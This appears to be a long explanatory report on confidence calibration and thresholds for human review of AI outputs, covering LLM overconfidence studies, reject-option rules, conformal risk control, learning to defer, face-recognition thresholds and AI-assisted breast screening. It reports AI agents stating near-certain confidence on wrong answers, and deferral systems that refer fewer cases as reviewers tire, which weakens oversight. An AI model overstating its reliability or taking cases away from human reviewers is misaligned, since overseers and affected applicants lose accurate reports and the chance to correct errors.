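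A model's stated confidence can be very reliable on easy factual questions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions and found ECEs of 0.03 and 0.05 and AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94. These figures are rough because the models made only nine and eight mistakes. With the answers kept fixed, rewording the request for a confidence score moved between 4% and 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. A provider who edits the prompt should therefore recalibrate, even if the model stays the same.

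*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested AI agents on document work, which is closer to what a bank or an insurer might want. The agents answered 41 questions about invented finance and insurance files, three times each. When they saw only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90% for all 123 answers, but only 83% were correct. Sending answers with a stated confidence below 90% to a human reviewer would have caught none of the errors. Fable 5 was nearly calibrated in that test, but somewhat overconfident when irrelevant documents surrounded the evidence. Sánchez, who works for Toryx, found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong, so the true overconfidence may be smaller.

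The next table shows these results alongside those for programming and mathematics. The rows from Sánchez cover only answers with a stated confidence of at least 90%.

| Study | Task | Model | Average stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sánchez | Questions, relevant documents only | Fable 5 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Sánchez | Questions, relevant documents only | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5% | 82.9% |
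| Sánchez | Questions, irrelevant documents added | Fable 5 | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| Sánchez | Questions, irrelevant documents added | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Programming | GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Programming | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Programming | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Khaitan and colleagues | Open conjectures | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 61.7% | 10.3% |

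Success falls much faster than stated confidence as the tasks get harder, although the rows aren't strictly comparable because the models and methods differ. A provider who calibrates on easy cases will probably overestimate how reliable the system is on hard ones.

Confidence scores are also less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averages stated confidence over repeated answers that agree. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 17.6% on tasks like those in the training data and 30.5% on others. A new training method reduced these figures to 9.7% and 18.2%, so confidence on unfamiliar tasks was still about as badly calibrated as it had been on familiar tasks before the new training.

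Repeated answers all come from the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Meyer and colleagues found that agreement ranked answers less well than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.79. For four of DeepSeek's nine mistakes, three further attempts all repeated the wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 answers per question from the older model GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science. At least 80% of the answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority was wrong in 48% of those cases.

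Asking different models has limited value. In the programming study, before any work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure for 87% of the tasks. Only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) finds that reasoning improves calibration, based on the confidence a model states after reasoning. Nakkiran and colleagues reach a seemingly contrary result, but they measure how answers are distributed across many attempts, so the two results can both be true. A provider should specify which kind of score its instructions refer to.

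All these measurements depend on correct reference answers, because a model that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident if the tester marks that answer wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrects faulty questions and answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of expert-level questions. With the corrections, Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error falls from 56% to 49%.

### Long texts and chains of actions

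Suppose a language model writes a two-page summary of a benefits claim and attaches a confidence of 0.9. The number could mean that 90% of the statements are true or that there is a 90% chance that all of them are, which are very different claims. If a summary contains 20 statements and each has a 95% chance of being true, on average one of them will be false.

One solution is to score smaller units. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) divides a text into checkable claims and gives each a confidence score, and *LoVeC* (2025) includes scores for single sentences. A reviewer could then check only the doubtful statements. Meyer and colleagues tried scoring 100 claims from short biographies. The average confidence was 0.92 for claims that Wikipedia supported and 0.83 for those it contradicted, but there were only five contradicted claims, and one of them had a confidence of at least 0.90. Scores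 for individual claims also can't reveal an omission, such as the claimant's disability being left out of a summary.

Lin and colleagues prove that when an agent carries out a series of actions, calibrated scores for the single steps don't guarantee a calibrated score for the whole task. For example, a task might have ten steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and fail if any step fails. If the steps fail independently, the chance of overall success is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they all fail on the same illegible documents, it is 95%, and if each fails on different documents, it is only 50%. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes would succeed more often.

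A confidence score has to be calibrated against the outcome of the whole task. Stated confidence is a weak starting point. Lin and colleagues found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. In the programming study, it usually fell as the work went on, but by about the same amount in successful and failed attempts.

Training can make an agent's confidence scores more reliable. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) describes a small agent trained to predict the final result at every step. On recorded attempts at text games and simulated shopping, the AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. In a separate experiment with live attempts at one of the games, the ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Nobody knows yet whether this would work for an agent that handles real benefits claims.

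A score that arrives with the final answer may also come too late. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that agents can change databases and issue commands that nobody can reverse. The reviewer needs the score before an agent cancels someone's benefit payments, for example. To calibrate this earlier score, the provider needs many completed runs whose outcomes people have checked, and *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes such runs as expensive to collect.

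## How to set the threshold for human review

If a system's confidence scores match how often its outputs are correct, the provider can use them to decide which outputs a person should review. Review is worthwhile when the expected harm from leaving an output unreviewed exceeds the cost of reviewing it plus the expected harm from the reviewer's own mistakes.

### The cost rule

Let c be an output's calibrated confidence, L the harm if the output is wrong, r the cost of a review, and h the share of referred cases that the reviewer gets wrong. If the output takes effect without review, the expected harm is (1 − c)L. A review costs r + hL. The system should therefore refer the output when

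(1 − c)L > r + hL

which is the same as

c < 1 − h − r/L

The right-hand side is the referral threshold.

C. K. Chow worked out a simpler version in 1970 for pattern-recognition machines that may decline to answer. This became known as the reject option. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) explains that the best strategy in Chow's model is to abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds a fixed penalty for abstaining. The model doesn't include a reviewer who could also be wrong. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds one and derives the formula above.

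Suppose a review costs €20 and the reviewer gets 4% of referred cases wrong.

| Harm of an error (L) | r/L | Referral threshold |
|---|---|---|
| €200 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| €2,000 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| €20,000 | 0.001 | 0.959 |

The harm grows a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom, but the threshold cannot exceed 0.96. When the harm is severe, the cost of a review hardly matters, and the reviewer's error rate, h, sets the limit. If the system is 97% likely to be right, a reviewer who gets 4% of such cases wrong makes the decision less reliable. Cutting h to 0.01 would raise the limit to 0.99 and make many more reviews worthwhile, so a provider whose system can do serious harm should improve the quality of review before fine-tuning the threshold.

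Under this formula, careless reviewers raise h, which lowers the threshold and sends fewer cases to review. A bank can't use this to justify less oversight, because the Act requires it to assign competent people. If the threshold is low because h is high, the bank needs to improve the review.

If a system chooses the more likely of two answers, a threshold of 0.86 sends every applicant with a default risk between 0.14 and 0.86 to a reviewer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability does not affect the decision outside such a band. Providers with little test data should therefore focus on checking calibration near the threshold.

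### What the cost rule assumes

The rule gives wrong answers if the scores are wrong. The overconfident system in the previous section was right in only 93% of the 500 cases it scored 0.95. At a threshold of 0.95, the bank sends none of these cases to a reviewer. If an error does €2,000 of harm, each case costs €140 on average without a review and €100 with one, so the bank loses an average of €40 per case by skipping the review. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class, which here would mean one for flagged applicants and one for the rest. Separate thresholds also make sense if a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong approval.

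The reviewer's error rate has to be measured on referred cases, which are usually harder than average. A loan officer who gets 4% of ordinary files wrong might get 10% of referred ones wrong, which would lower the threshold for a harm of €2,000 from 0.95 to 0.89. The rule also assumes that all referred cases are equally hard and that all reviewers are equally good and immediately available. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* lists reviewer skill, correlated errors and queues among the factors a practical version may need to include.

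The most doubtful assumption is that the harm can be measured in money. A provider could estimate the extra interest a wrongly refused borrower pays elsewhere, but there is no comparable figure for a wrongly rejected asylum claim. The formula also adds the applicant's loss to the bank's wage bill as though the same person bore both.

### Capping the error rate instead

Franc and colleagues describe two alternatives that don't require the provider to assign a loss to human review. The provider can set a maximum error rate for outputs that take effect without review and then maximize coverage, the share of outputs that do so. Or it can fix the coverage and minimize the error rate. They prove that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's model, referring every case whose expected loss is above some value.

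One consequence is that a provider who refuses to price a harm still implies a price. Rearranging the cost rule for a threshold t gives

L = r / (1 − h − t)

With the same reviewer as before, a threshold of 0.95 implies a harm of €2,000 per error, and a threshold of 0.90 implies only €333. A benefits office would struggle to defend €333 as the harm of wrongly refusing someone's housing benefit. The formula is therefore useful for checking a threshold chosen in some other way.

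To cap the error rate, the provider needs to know how it changes with coverage. A graph of the two is called a risk-coverage curve. For the system from the previous section, with its 1,000 test cases, it has three points:

| Refer outputs scored below | Coverage | Wrong outputs that take effect | Error rate among unreferred cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No referral | 100% | 225 of 1,000 | 22.5% |
| 0.70 | 80% | 125 of 800 | 15.6% |
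| 0.90 | 50% | 35 of 500 | 7.0% |

A provider who caps the error rate at 10% has to refer half of all cases to a person. No threshold can lower the error rate to 5%, because even the most confident outputs are wrong 7% of the time. To reach 5%, the provider would need a better model or would have to refer every case.

### Selective classification with guaranteed risk

The 7% in the table is an estimate from 500 cases, and the true rate could be higher. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, devised a way to choose a threshold that allows for this uncertainty:

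1. The provider chooses a maximum error rate, such as 2%, and an acceptable chance δ that the guarantee fails, such as 5%.
2. It collects m cases with known answers that the model has not seen in training, and sorts them by confidence.
3. It tries a threshold in the middle of the list, counts the errors above it, and calculates the highest true error rate that is still plausible given that count.
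4. If this upper bound is below the maximum, it tries a lower threshold, which increases coverage. Otherwise it tries a higher one.
5. It repeats this about log₂ m times, halving the remaining range each time.

Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. The method compensates by dividing δ by the number of thresholds tested, so each upper bound is stricter than it would be for a single test.

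Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with δ set to 0.1%. Their model mislabelled about 6.5% of images when it labelled every image.

| Maximum error rate | Coverage on new images | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% |

Going from a maximum of 5% to 1% multiplies the number of referrals by five, from 4% to 21% of images.

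The guarantee requires the test cases to be independent draws from the same population as future cases, so a provider who tests on one city's loan applicants has no guarantee for another city's. The scores don't need to be calibrated. If they rank the cases badly, the provider will get low coverage or a bound far from its target, but the bound still holds.

### How many test cases a provider needs

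The upper bound b in step 3 comes from the binomial distribution. If the provider finds k errors in m unreferred cases, b is the solution of

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ

Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of m. With no errors, this reduces to (1 − b)ᵐ = δ. To conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the provider needs 299 test cases without an error. For an error rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995.

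These numbers include only cases above the threshold. If coverage is 50%, the provider has to collect about twice as many, and someone has to establish the right answer for each. The numbers also hold only if the provider fixed the threshold beforehand. If it searched through ten thresholds, it would need 528 cases instead of 299.

A test that allows no errors will also fail many good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass a 299-case test only 22% of the time. Allowing one error requires 473 cases, and allowing two requires 628. A provider should decide how many errors to allow before testing, because adding cases until the result looks good invalidates the calculation.

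### Conformal risk control

A newer method, conformal risk control, uses simpler arithmetic but gives a different guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start by defining a loss for each case. For referral, the loss could be 1 if a wrong output takes effect without review and 0 otherwise. With n test cases and a target α, the provider chooses the lowest threshold at which

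(unreferred errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next, unseen case as an error, which is the worst it could be.

Suppose the target is 5% for the system above. Referring outputs scored below 0.70 leaves 125 errors unreferred, and 126/1,001 is 12.6%, which is above the target. Referring those scored below 0.90 leaves 35, and 36/1,001 is 3.6%, so the provider chooses 0.90. The error rate among the unreferred cases is still 7%, because the method limits unreferred errors as a share of all cases, including those sent to a reviewer. A deployer who takes the 5% to mean that 95% of automatic decisions are right will be mistaken, so the instructions for use need to state which rate the 5% refers to.

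The guarantee assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and that the loss never increases as the threshold rises. The loss above meets the second condition because a higher threshold can only move errors to the reviewer. The error rate among unreferred cases can increase, however. If 5 of 100 unreferred outputs are wrong and a higher threshold sends 20 correct ones to the reviewer, the rate rises from 5% to 6.25%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the loss can increase with the threshold, their method can miss its target by almost any amount.

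*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to this case. The provider measures how much the result changes when it leaves out one test case at a time, and tightens the target by that amount. In an experiment with 1,000 test images and a target accuracy of 90%, the correction was only 0.006. Accuracy among images not referred for review was just below 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it. However, the correction was estimated from resampled data, and Angelopoulos leaves it to future work to prove that such estimates are reliable.

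Both versions hold only on average over many possible test sets. In one of the 2022 experiments, a system that marked tumours in medical images was supposed to miss at most 10% of the tumour area. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, it missed more than 10% in about 45% of the splits.

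| Method | What it limits | Strength of the guarantee | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geifman and El-Yaniv | Error rate among unreferred cases | Holds with a chosen probability, such as 95% | Independent test cases from the same population as future cases |
| Angelopoulos and colleagues | Unreferred errors as a share of all cases | Holds on average | Exchangeable cases and a loss that never rises with the threshold |
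| Angelopoulos | Error rate among unreferred cases | Holds on average | Exchangeable cases and a reliable correction |

Most providers will collect one test set and set one threshold. For them, the guarantee by Geifman and El-Yaniv is more useful than one that holds on average over possible test sets, which does little to protect applicants if the provider's test set happens to be unrepresentative.

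A count of errors is too crude when errors differ in size, such as overpaying a benefit by €10 or by €1,000. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) describes a method that can instead limit the average cost of the errors.

Similar guarantees exist for language models. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) uses language models to judge which of two answers people would prefer. On a set of comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people, the method guaranteed more than 80% agreement while judging almost 80% of the cases. But it passes doubtful cases to a stronger model, and under Article 14 a second model cannot replace a human reviewer.

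### Learning to defer

A single threshold treats all cases with the same model confidence alike, even if the reviewer is good at some and bad at others. Learning to defer instead compares the model with the reviewer on each case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that, if all errors are equally bad and reviews are free, the best rule is to send a case to the reviewer whenever the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the model.

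Suppose the model has a confidence of 0.80 for the newcomer from the previous section, and the loan officer would be right 90% of the time. For the applicant with the ordinary file, the model has a confidence of 0.60, and the officer would be right 55% of the time. A referral threshold of 0.70 sends the officer only the applicant with the ordinary file, while learning to defer sends only the newcomer.

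Mozannar and Sontag explain why training a model together with the rule for referring cases to a human can work better than the simpler method of training the model first, estimating the reviewer's accuracy separately, and then comparing the two. Suppose the officer judges one of two groups of applicants perfectly, and the model is too simple to fit both groups. A model trained alone would be poor at both, but one trained with the referral rule can be fitted to the second group because the officer handles the first.

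That specialisation is risky in a product for sale. The model would perform badly on the officer's group if a deployer with different staff, or no staff available, let it decide those cases. The provider would also need a record of reviewers' decisions on cases with known answers, which it may not have for new customers. For most providers, a plain threshold with extra rules for unfamiliar inputs is probably the safer starting point.

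Reviewers' accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy patients in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's system learns how a reviewer's accuracy changes over a session, can also track their recent results, and refers fewer cases when the reviewer is doing badly. In tests with simulated reviewers whose accuracy followed that of real people labelling photographs, it raised the combined accuracy from 90.4% to about 93.8% in the most favourable of three cases. Replaying the real answers of the person in that case gave a gain of 3.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 6.0. On chest X-rays the AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.837, but the reviewers were simulated and their fatigue was deliberately exaggerated.

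Mou and colleagues warn that the model takes over more cases when it rates the reviewer as unreliable, which reduces oversight just when nobody is well placed to notice the model's errors. They also warn that employers could use the records to monitor staff. A deployer that knows its reviewers tire by late morning could give them a break instead of shifting cases to the model. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) does set both a lower and an upper limit on the reviewer's workload, so the system can't gradually stop referring cases.

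### When there are more referrals than reviewers can handle

Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications a day and, with a threshold of 0.90, refers 500 of them for human review. An officer who spends 20 minutes on each can review 24 in an eight-hour day, so the bank needs 21 officers. It has ten, who can review 240 a day.

If the bank lowers the threshold to match what its staff can review, so that only 240 cases qualify, the officers see all 200 outputs scored 0.60 and 40 of those scored 0.80. Of the 760 that take effect without review, 113 are wrong, an error rate of 14.9%. This is more than double the earlier 7% and well above the 10% cap.

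Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that when reviewers can take only a fixed share of cases, they should get the ones where their advantage over the model is largest. The limit raises the advantage a reviewer needs before a case is sent to them, and economists call this increase a shadow price. In one experiment, two image classifiers, each trained on a different hospital's data, shared cases from a third hospital equally. The error rate was about 23% while the system was still learning which classifier was better on which cases, compared with an optimistic estimate of 16% if that information had been available from the start.

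The shadow price measures the cost of the staff shortage. Outputs scored 0.80 are right only 70% of the time. If an error does €2,000 of harm, leaving one of these outputs unreviewed costs €600 on average, while reviewing it costs €100. Each review the bank cannot fit in therefore has a net cost of €500, and applicants bear nearly all of it if the harm falls on them. One more officer, doing 24 reviews a day, would save about €12,000 a day after the cost of the reviews.

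Queues complicate this further. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, study a language model whose doubtful answers wait for an expert. They assume that the expert is always right, and find that the best threshold is

1 − (review cost + congestion cost) / error cost

Each additional referral causes extra delay, so the threshold falls as the queue grows. When the queue is full, the system has to accept the model's answer without human review.

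This minimises total cost, but it is a poor rule for high-risk systems because two people with identical files would get different protection depending on how busy the office was. A deployer with a backlog should hold the outputs until someone can review them, or accept fewer cases. It should lower the threshold only within the range that the provider has tested. Holding outputs can also cause harm, since a claimant may need the money this week, and the deployer then needs more staff.

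In the same study, when all 20 attempts by the model Qwen3-4B gave the same answer to a medical exam question, that answer was right only 79% of the time. A policy that treated this uncalibrated agreement rate as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the avoidable cost of the best method that learned from reviews. However, any system that learns from reviews gets feedback on an output only if a reviewer checks it. If the system overestimates its accuracy on some type of case, it stops referring those cases and never gets the evidence that would correct it. Saketos and colleagues counter this by assuming low accuracy until enough reviews have come in. A deployer can get similar protection by also having reviewers check a random sample of the unreferred outputs.

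Existing methods give little help with staffing. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) compares several and finds that none both controls the error rate and fully accounts for the review workload. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), earlier work maximises or reports coverage (the share of cases decided without human review) but doesn't guarantee both a minimum coverage and the error rate. A deployer needs to know both the error rate and the workload, since a system that meets its error-rate target by referring twice as many cases as expected will overwhelm the reviewers.

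### What the instructions for use could contain

Article 13 does not prescribe a format for recording a threshold. The entry below is for an invented system that proposes whether a claimant meets the income condition for housing benefit. The provider capped the error rate at 2% among claims not referred for human review. It chose the threshold using one set of claims and measured the results on another, since using the same claims for both would make the error rate look lower than it is.

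The monthly check in the last row is a random sample of 300 unreferred claims. At the measured error rate, chance alone would produce nine or more errors only about once in seven years, so finding that many is a good reason to stop.

**Illustration only, not an official form**

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Referral threshold | 0.95. A caseworker decides every claim scored below this before any letter goes out. The deployer may raise the threshold but not lower it. |
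| Coverage | 65% (2,600 of 4,000 test claims; 95% interval 63.5% to 66.5%). Expect about 350 referrals per 1,000 claims, or 117 hours of work at 20 minutes each. |
| Error rate at or above the threshold | 1.2% (31 of 2,600; 95% interval 0.8% to 1.7%). Of the 31 errors, 12 were wrong refusals and 19 were wrong awards. |
| Test population | Claims from three municipal offices, January to June 2027. Two caseworkers decided each claim independently without seeing the system's output, and a third settled disagreements. |
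| Known gaps | Only 140 of the 2,600 claims came from self-employed people, too few for a reliable separate error rate. The test included no claims with foreign payslips, so the system refers all of these. |
| Conditions that void these figures | A new model version; a change in the income rules or the claim form; use for any other benefit; a referral rate outside 30% to 40% for a full month; nine or more errors in the monthly check. Until the provider has retested the system, a caseworker decides every claim. |

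## Thresholds where errors can be counted: biometrics, medical devices and infrastructure

How strict a referral threshold should be depends on several features of the category of use, including the severity of an error. A threshold of 0.95 might suit a benefits office but make no sense for a gas valve. Under the cost rule, greater severity raises the threshold, but only up to the limit set by the reviewer's own error rate.

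When a review has to take place depends on whether the harm can be reversed. A benefits office can repay a claimant it underpaid last month, so checking a sample of decisions afterwards is still useful. Nobody can undo unnecessary surgery, so the check must come before the operation. The draft logging standard, which iTeh publishes in part, requires providers to consider whether the harm from each hazardous situation is irreversible. If it is, the logs must be kept until someone can identify and attribute the harm.

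The decision threshold should be set to make the worse error less likely. A border gate that wrongly rejects a traveller delays them by a few minutes while a guard checks them, but accepting an impostor defeats the gate's purpose, so the gate should require strong evidence before declaring a match. A fire alarm should go off on weaker evidence, because missing a fire is worse than a false alarm. The time available for review also matters, because a threshold that refers cases to a person doesn't help if the harm happens before that person can review them.

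The last feature is whether anybody learns the right answer. If nobody does, a provider can't measure an error rate and can only guess at a threshold. In biometrics, medical devices and infrastructure, somebody usually does find out, though sometimes only after years.

| | Police face search | Breast screening | Gas pressure protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two errors | Suspecting an innocent person; not finding an offender | Recalling a healthy woman; missing a cancer | Shutting down needlessly; failing to shut down |
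| Worse error | Disputed | Usually the missed cancer | Failing to shut down |
| Reversible? | Only partly, once police have arrested someone | A recall mostly is, a late diagnosis often isn't | A shutdown is, an explosion isn't |
| Time for review | Hours or days | Days | Seconds or less |
| When the truth comes out | If the investigation settles who it was | Within weeks of a recall, or up to two years after a miss | At once, but dangerous events are rare |

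### Why a large database multiplies false matches

A face recognition system calculates a similarity score for two pictures and declares a match if the score reaches the match threshold. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between pictures of different people that the system declares a match. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between pictures of the same person that it rejects.

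A passport gate makes one comparison per traveller. A search compares one face with every face in a database, and each of them is another chance of a false match. If the false match rate is f and the database holds N faces, none of them the right one, the expected number of false candidates is Nf, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, a search of a million faces returns ten false candidates on average and almost always returns at least one. To keep the chance of any false candidate at 1 in 1,000, the false match rate would have to be about one in a billion. The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, which is not quite true because some people have faces that resemble many others.

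Searches therefore have their own pair of error rates. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that return someone. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for people who are in the database that fail to return them. NIST (2021), the US standards institute that runs the best-known tests of face recognition, distinguishes "investigation", with the threshold at zero, from "identification", with a threshold above zero. In an investigation, the system always returns its best candidates, and a person has to reject most of them.

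### Numbers in EU border law

Unlike the AI Act, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) sets maximum error rates. It covers biometric matching in the Entry/Exit System, which registers the faces and fingerprints of non-EU nationals who come for short stays.

| Task | Permitted false positives | Maximum misses |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming one identity by fingerprint | 0.05% of comparisons | 0.5% |
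| Confirming one identity by face | 0.05% of comparisons | 1% |
| Searching the database by fingerprint | 0.1% of searches | 1.5% |
| Searching by face and fingerprint together | 0.1% of searches | 1% |

Each row fixes one error rate and caps the other, so a supplier can't meet the target by adjusting the threshold to improve one rate at the expense of the other. For faces at the gate, the permitted miss rate is twenty times the false match rate, which fits the difference in harm between the two errors. No row covers searching by face alone. A system that only just met the 0.05% limit at the gate would produce about 500 false candidates in a search of a million faces.

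Biometric Update's *EES records 66m border crossings in first six months despite rollout friction* reports 66 million crossings in the system's first six months. If each crossing had involved one face comparison at the maximum miss rate of 1%, the gates would have wrongly rejected up to 660,000 genuine travellers, whom border guards would have had to check by hand.

The decision also shows how to count errors when nobody knows the true identities in advance. The system searches the database for a match to a traveller's biometrics but leaves out that traveller's own record, so any match must be false. The EU agency that runs the database has to repeat such measurements at least monthly, on data from real border crossings. A provider of a police or access-control system could use the same method almost unchanged.

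The technology has improved since 2019. In NIST's 2024 results, an NEC algorithm missed only 0.15% of people at a false positive identification rate of 0.1%, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). That is well within the EU's limit for faces and fingerprints combined, although the test images were different. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in the latest round. According to ID Tech's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026), the company claims first place in every mugshot scenario, including one with 12 million identities, and over 40% fewer errors on visa photographs than its 2025 entry. A police force can't use these rankings to predict how many false matches it would get from its own blurred pictures.

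### The British dispute over police searches

Outside the EU, British police have already debated who should choose a match threshold and on what evidence. Forces search the Police National Database for faces from CCTV, phones and doorbells. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), they run around 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs. A trained operator and then an investigating officer review the candidates, and both are supposed to treat a match as intelligence, not evidence.

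In September 2024, UK police chiefs learned that their facial recognition algorithm, made by Cognitec, was more likely to suggest the wrong people when the picture showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, uses police documents to describe what followed. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced potential matches from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

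The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) contains the test results behind the dispute. The laboratory used good photographs to search for 401 volunteers in a gallery of about 180,000 images.

| Match threshold | Right person missed, per 1,000 searches for someone in the gallery | False match returned, per 1,000 searches for someone not in it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 |
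| 0.85 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 |

With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The threshold is there to prevent false matches for people who aren't in the gallery, and these increase quickly as it is lowered. If half of all searches are for people who aren't in the gallery, going from 0.80 to 0.75 adds two or three correct matches per 1,000 searches, along with 52 searches that return a false match.

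At a threshold of 0.80, searches returned a false match for 9.9% of the Black women and 0.1% of the white women. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the system found only 83% of the Black men who were in the gallery, compared with 90.5% of the white men.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists which threshold the police now use. The Home Office does say that at the operational setting the algorithm finds over 99% of people who are in the database, which in the laboratory's test happens only at a threshold of about 0.80 or below. Nobody can work out the police's real error rates from the laboratory's table, because the real database is roughly 100 times larger than the test gallery and the false positive rate does not scale simply with size. If every image added the same risk, the rate at 0.80 would grow from 2.7% to about 94%, and nearly every search would return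 someone. But 44% of searches returned nobody before the change, perhaps because poor pictures get low scores against everyone.

The forces had reason to complain, because a missed match can leave a violent offender free and officers check every candidate. But the fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show that the higher threshold was wrong, because an empty result is correct when the person isn't in the database. At 25,000 searches a month, about 10,500 more came back empty, and the higher threshold should be judged by how many of those would have returned the right person at the lower one. In the laboratory, going from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of correct matches, though the loss was probably larger with CCTV images. The council could have measured this by rerunning a few hundred solved cases at both settings, but there is no sign that it did so before lowering the threshold again.

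The case for the lower threshold depends on human checks, which proved inconsistent. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that some investigators didn't know a match was only intelligence, and that officers had relied too heavily on matches in a small number of cases, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC) said the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design".

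Outsiders could do little about this because they didn't know about it. Ministers heard of the bias in October 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it learned of the bias more than a year later. In the EU, Article 13 would require the provider to give police the system's accuracy figures. The two-person check would also apply unless the law waived it, but neither rule would make the choice of threshold public.

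The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from IDEMIA. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that the algorithm found everyone and returned no false matches, for all groups, at thresholds between 3052 and 3981. Cognitec's thresholds use a different scale, so a rule such as "at least 0.8" can't be carried over when the software changes. A policy should specify error rates and let the provider convert them into a threshold score.

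A measured rate of zero is also hard to interpret without the sample size. Cognitec's algorithm had no false matches at 0.90 either, but its 3,914 searches used pictures of only 401 people. If each person counts as one independent test, the true rate could still be as high as 0.7%.

### A risk score that decides how many radiologists look

Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read every screening mammogram. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, an AI system gave each examination in one group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the system's marks on suspicious areas. In the other group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

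Hernström and colleagues reported the recalls and the workload in 2025, and Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, so counting them measures what screening missed.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
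| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

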